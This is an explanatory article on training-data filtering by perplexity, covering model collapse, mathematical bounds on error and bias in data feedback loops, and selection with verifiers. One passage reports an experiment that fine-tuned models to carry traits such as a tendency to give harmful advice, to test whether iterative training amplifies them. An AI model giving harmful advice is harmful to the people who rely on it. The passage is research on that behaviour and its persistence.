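Temperature is a setting that makes a model's choices more or less predictable. At 0.5, the software squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the most probable word's probability rises from 50% to 73%. If the model's probabilities matched people's choices exactly, the first two rows would be equal, so for a good model, most of the difference should come from settings that favour likely words.

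The example uses the same model to write and score the text. Another model would assign somewhat different probabilities, so the advantage should shrink, though models trained on similar text probably assign high probability to many of the same word choices. Binoculars, one of the detectors that Visokay and colleagues used, provides indirect evidence for this in English. It recognises machine-written text by a ratio of perplexities from a pair of models, without training on examples. They ran it only on English pages because it caught only 15% of the machine-written text in a multilingual test. It also wrongly flagged more .gov and .edu pages than a trained classifier did, perhaps because official prose is predictable too.

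*Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect directly by having the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 score its own documents and three collections of human writing. The model's own documents typically had low perplexities. Wikipedia articles scored nearly as low, while BBC news and abstracts of computational linguistics papers scored much higher. This supports the argument only for a model scoring its own text. In practice, a small reference model more often scores text from many other models, and its preference for machine-written text may be weaker.

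Other filters may not remove machine-written text either. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated YouTube comments with 35 language models and report that the comments remained viable after the kind of filtering used for pretraining. Even the best mixtures of these comments were less varied than human comments.

Even a moderate bias for or against machine-written text changes its share of the selected data. If models wrote 24% of a pool and low selection at 50% keeps four-fifths of that text, it makes up 38% of the selection. If high selection at the same rate keeps only a fifth of it, its share falls to about 10%. A reference model trained on the low selection would predict machine-written text even better, so a second round of low selection would favour that text more strongly.

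### Model collapse and keeping the original text

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea of model collapse in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. When each model trains on its predecessor's output, rare patterns gradually disappear and the output becomes less varied.

Part of the cause is sampling, because a rare phrase may be missing from the documents a model generates to train its successor. A successor trained only on those documents can't learn the phrase, and neither can any later model. Gambetta and colleagues cite a result by Suresh and others that the time a model takes to forget a word is linearly related to how often the word appears in the original text.

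Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. They proved that the error stays below a fixed limit if each round adds its output to the original text and all earlier output.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each model estimates a quantity from its training data, and each round's data adds a random error with an average squared size of 1. If new data replaces the old, the errors add up, and the expected squared error after n rounds is n. If the data accumulates in equal batches, the nth batch is only 1/n of the total, so its error counts for 1/n and its squared error for 1/n². The total is

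1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the expected squared error is 10 with replacement and 1.55 with accumulation.

The web accumulates text to some extent because old pages stay online. Developers can also reuse old crawls, as Ettinger and colleagues did with 104 snapshots. But the proof requires the original text to stay in the training set, and a filter that favors machine-written text keeps it in place of human text. Over several rounds, this could turn accumulation into something closer to replacement, even if the raw pool still contains every original page.

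### Selecting text that surprises the model

High selection should have the opposite effect, and Gambetta and colleagues tested this over ten steps. In each step, a model extended 1,000 64-token passages of human text to 128 tokens, and the team then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 documents.

When those documents were all the model's own output from the previous step, the model collapsed. In the run that combined all three collections, the variety of words in the output fell by about 7.5%. Accuracy at choosing the sensible ending to a short passage fell by about 23% of its starting value. By the last step, many continuations just repeated one sentence until the text ended.

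In the alternative version, the team pooled 15,000 human documents with everything the models had written so far, scored the pool with the current model, and selected the 1,000 documents with the highest perplexity. Word variety stayed about as high as with training on random human documents, and accuracy was slightly better. The same pattern held for three other models.

Humans wrote nearly all the selected documents, even though roughly 40% of the pool was machine-written by the end. The filter therefore worked largely as a detector of human writing, which is useful when nobody has labelled the pool. The result also supports the worry about low selection, because machine-written text that is scarce at the top of the ranking must be more common lower down.

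The selection also alternated between sources. After a model had trained mostly on news, it assigned news lower perplexity, so the next selection favoured scientific abstracts, and the one after that favoured news again. The example of poems and recipes suggested that repeatedly selecting high-perplexity text from a raw pool would cause this alternation. Wikipedia supplied fewer than 100 of the 1,000 documents at each step, so a developer who used this method for pretraining could lose a lot of plain factual prose.

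In a separate test, the team sorted 10,000 human documents into ten equal groups by perplexity, did the same with 10,000 machine-written ones, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each group. Low-perplexity text made the models' next-token predictions more certain, whether people or a model had written it. But the test covered only a single round, and training on predictable text could be expected to have this effect.

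Selecting for high perplexity would favour random strings and garbled scans, but the pools contained neither. Gambetta and colleagues suggest setting an upper limit on perplexity to exclude such text.

### When no human text is left

In Mitchell's six-generation experiment, the pool held only the current model's output, which is a harsher case. Every chain of models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each generation wrote two long documents on each of 40 topics. The filter kept half of these documents for training, with equal numbers of encyclopedic, scientific, conversational and creative pieces.

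One filter kept the documents with the highest entropy. At each position, it computed

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

over the possible tokens t, then averaged this over the document. For the four-word example above, the entropy is 1.75 bits whichever word the writer chooses. Mitchell used this as a close relative of the method from Gambetta and colleagues, which he calls surplexity filtering. He describes surplexity as surprise multiplied by perplexity, whereas their 2024 formula is ordinary perplexity. If both factors are averages over the document, multiplying them leaves the ranking unchanged.

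The other filter needed no model. At each word i, it found the length Λᵢ of the shortest sequence starting there that had not already appeared in the document. The score for a document of n words is

score = n log₂ n / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λ_n)

In "the cat sat the cat ran", the first three words are new, so each has a length of 1. At the second "the", the shortest new sequence is "the cat ran", with a length of 3. The last two positions have lengths of 2 and 1. The lengths add up to 9, so the score is 6 × 2.58 / 9, or 1.72 bits per word. Six different words would score 2.58. Long repeated passages lower the score because they produce long matches.

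The table compares the last generation's documents with those from a chain that selected documents at random. It also includes two simpler filters Mitchell tried. One kept the documents a standard compression program could shrink least, and the other kept those with the fewest repeated four-word sequences.

| Filter | Distinct three-word sequences | Vocabulary | Repeated four-word sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
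| Model's entropy | +7% | +4% | −3% |
| Match length | +42% | +30% | −19% |
| Compression | +17% | +17% | −7% |
| Fewest repetitions | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

The entropy filter produced no statistically significant changes. The tests' focus on repetition can't fully explain the match-length filter's lead, because selecting directly for few repetitions produced no improvement.

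The entropy filter failed because its scores stopped distinguishing documents. Their standard deviation fell from 2.17 bits before fine-tuning to 0.13 bits after one generation, so from then on the filter selected documents almost at random. The spread of scores based on Mitchell's definition of surplexity shrank by a factor of 9 to 11. The same problem could arise in any loop where the model scores text much like the text it has just trained on.

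Filtering by match length made individual documents more varied, but its final documents resembled one another more than those from the randomly selected chain. Final documents from the entropy filter resembled one another less than the random chain's. No filter protected the model's general ability, as accuracy on the same kind of sentence-ending test fell from 72.9% to about 65% in every chain, mostly in the first generation.

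The experiment was very small by pretraining standards, but the match-length filter came out ahead again in a repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model, so the first result is less likely to have been luck.

These results are compatible with those of Gambetta and colleagues, because their pool contained human text that the filter could select and Mitchell's did not. Selecting for surprise seems to help mainly by bringing in text from outside the loop. There is little evidence that it can restore variety to a pool that has already lost it.

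### Whether biases grow

A loop might strengthen a model's opinions or habits as well as narrowing its vocabulary. Taori and Hashimoto derived a limit on this in 2022, before most of the machine-written web existed. In Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, and the next model trains on everything so far. If a newly trained model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, its bias never differs from the original human data's by more than

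(m + k) / m × δ

To derive the formula, suppose the training data has settled at a bias of b above the human level. The model adds δ, so its labels have a bias of b + δ. These labels make up k/(m + k) of the new data, so the bias is stable when b = k/(m + k) × (b + δ). Solving this gives b = kδ/m, and adding the model's δ gives the limit.

The limit is 1.3δ when models write 24% of new text and 5δ when they write 80%. The theorem doesn't include a filter, but a filter that changes the share of machine-written text would change the multiplier on δ. In the earlier example, selecting low-perplexity text would raise the multiplier to 1.6, and selecting high-perplexity text would lower it to 1.1. The filter could also add bias by favoring certain kinds of text.

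The size of δ depends on how the model selects labels. Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of hospital photographs are nurses and the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures shows which. A model that always gives the most likely label will label all of them nurses, while one that samples its labels will label two-thirds of them nurses and add no bias.

Taori and Hashimoto ran one experiment on photographs of activities in which about 70% of the labels were female. The first model predicted female for 90%. After 16 rounds in which the model supplied half of the new labels, the figure was 95%. The initial gap of 20 points (δ) was already too large for the limit to constrain how far the bias could grow.

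They also had GPT-2 complete sentences, with the model supplying 80% of the new data, and used the number of quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When GPT-2 sampled its words, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 quotation marks per completion over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the predicted limit. Toxicity stayed level with sampling and fell slightly with search.

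This matters for low selection because keeping only the most probable of many sampled texts resembles searching for the most probable text, so a filter could undo the stability that sampling provides. Nobody appears to have tested this with a perplexity filter on web text.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that amplification is rare without such pressure. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) They gave models traits such as mystical cheerfulness, pessimism about Nvidia's shares or a tendency to give harmful advice, then fine-tuned each new copy of the original model on the previous model's output.

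In the tests closest to pretraining, the models wrote free-form documents. Only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification, which the team defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in the fourth cycle or later. In the examples the team highlights, the trait grew when each cycle used 30 documents but not when it used 50. The models that amplified a trait usually also became less coherent.

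Traits grew reliably when the same model was trained over repeated cycles to prefer its latest answers to the original model's. Restarting from the original model each cycle mostly removed the effect. A filter that favours text like the model's own adds a somewhat similar preference, but developers usually pretrain each new model from scratch, which is closer to restarting each cycle.

Not all the evidence is reassuring. Roe and colleagues cite work by Wang and others (2025) in which political bias grew as GPT-2 trained repeatedly on its own political texts. Roe and colleagues' own training sets were also small, and their document experiments covered only three traits. A trait can still be a problem if it persists without growing, and in some of their chat experiments a trait lasted for 20 cycles.

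### Filters with outside information

Selection can improve machine-written data if the selector uses information that the generating model lacks. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that a model trained on a generator's unverified output did worse than the generator, even with 50 times as much training data. On a scale where random selection scores 0.5 and a perfect verifier scores 1, a verifier scoring about 0.6 was enough for the new model to outperform the generator, given enough data.

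Over many rounds, the verifier's errors limit further improvement, as in the statistical model from Yi and colleagues. They looked for the same pattern in two larger experiments. In one, a model learned to draw digits from 500 real images, then trained for 40 rounds on the tenth of its own drawings that a verifier scored as most realistic. Quality improved quickly, then levelled off below that of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Verifiers trained on fewer real images led to an earlier plateau or a decline. They also tended to reject styles of digit that were hard for the model to draw, so some variety was lost.

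In the other experiment, a 135-million-parameter language model wrote news summaries, and the team kept the one-eighth that best matched human-written ones. The model's scores rose for several rounds and then stabilised, while a model trained without the filter made no lasting progress. The plateaus fit the theory but don't prove that the verifier's bias caused them.

The amount of data used in each round also affects performance. In the mathematical reasoning experiments of *Spend Wisely* (2025), a separate model scored the output and selected what to train on. Performance rose and then fell when the amount of data stayed the same each round, but mostly kept improving when the amount grew.

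A verifier can also do harm if it selects for the wrong quality. Mitchell cites an experiment by Yanzhu Guo and others in which filtering for grammatical acceptability made output lose variety faster, because the filter kept conventional sentences and rejected inventive ones. A perplexity filter trained on clean text could easily do the same.

A reference model trained on an old copy of Wikipedia brings in information from outside the loop, and its standard stays fixed from round to round. By analogy with the result from Yi and colleagues, using it repeatedly would shift the corpus towards encyclopedic prose. A scorer retrained on each new selection has no fixed standard. As the machine-written share of its training text rises, the kind of text it scores as predictable shifts towards machine-written text.
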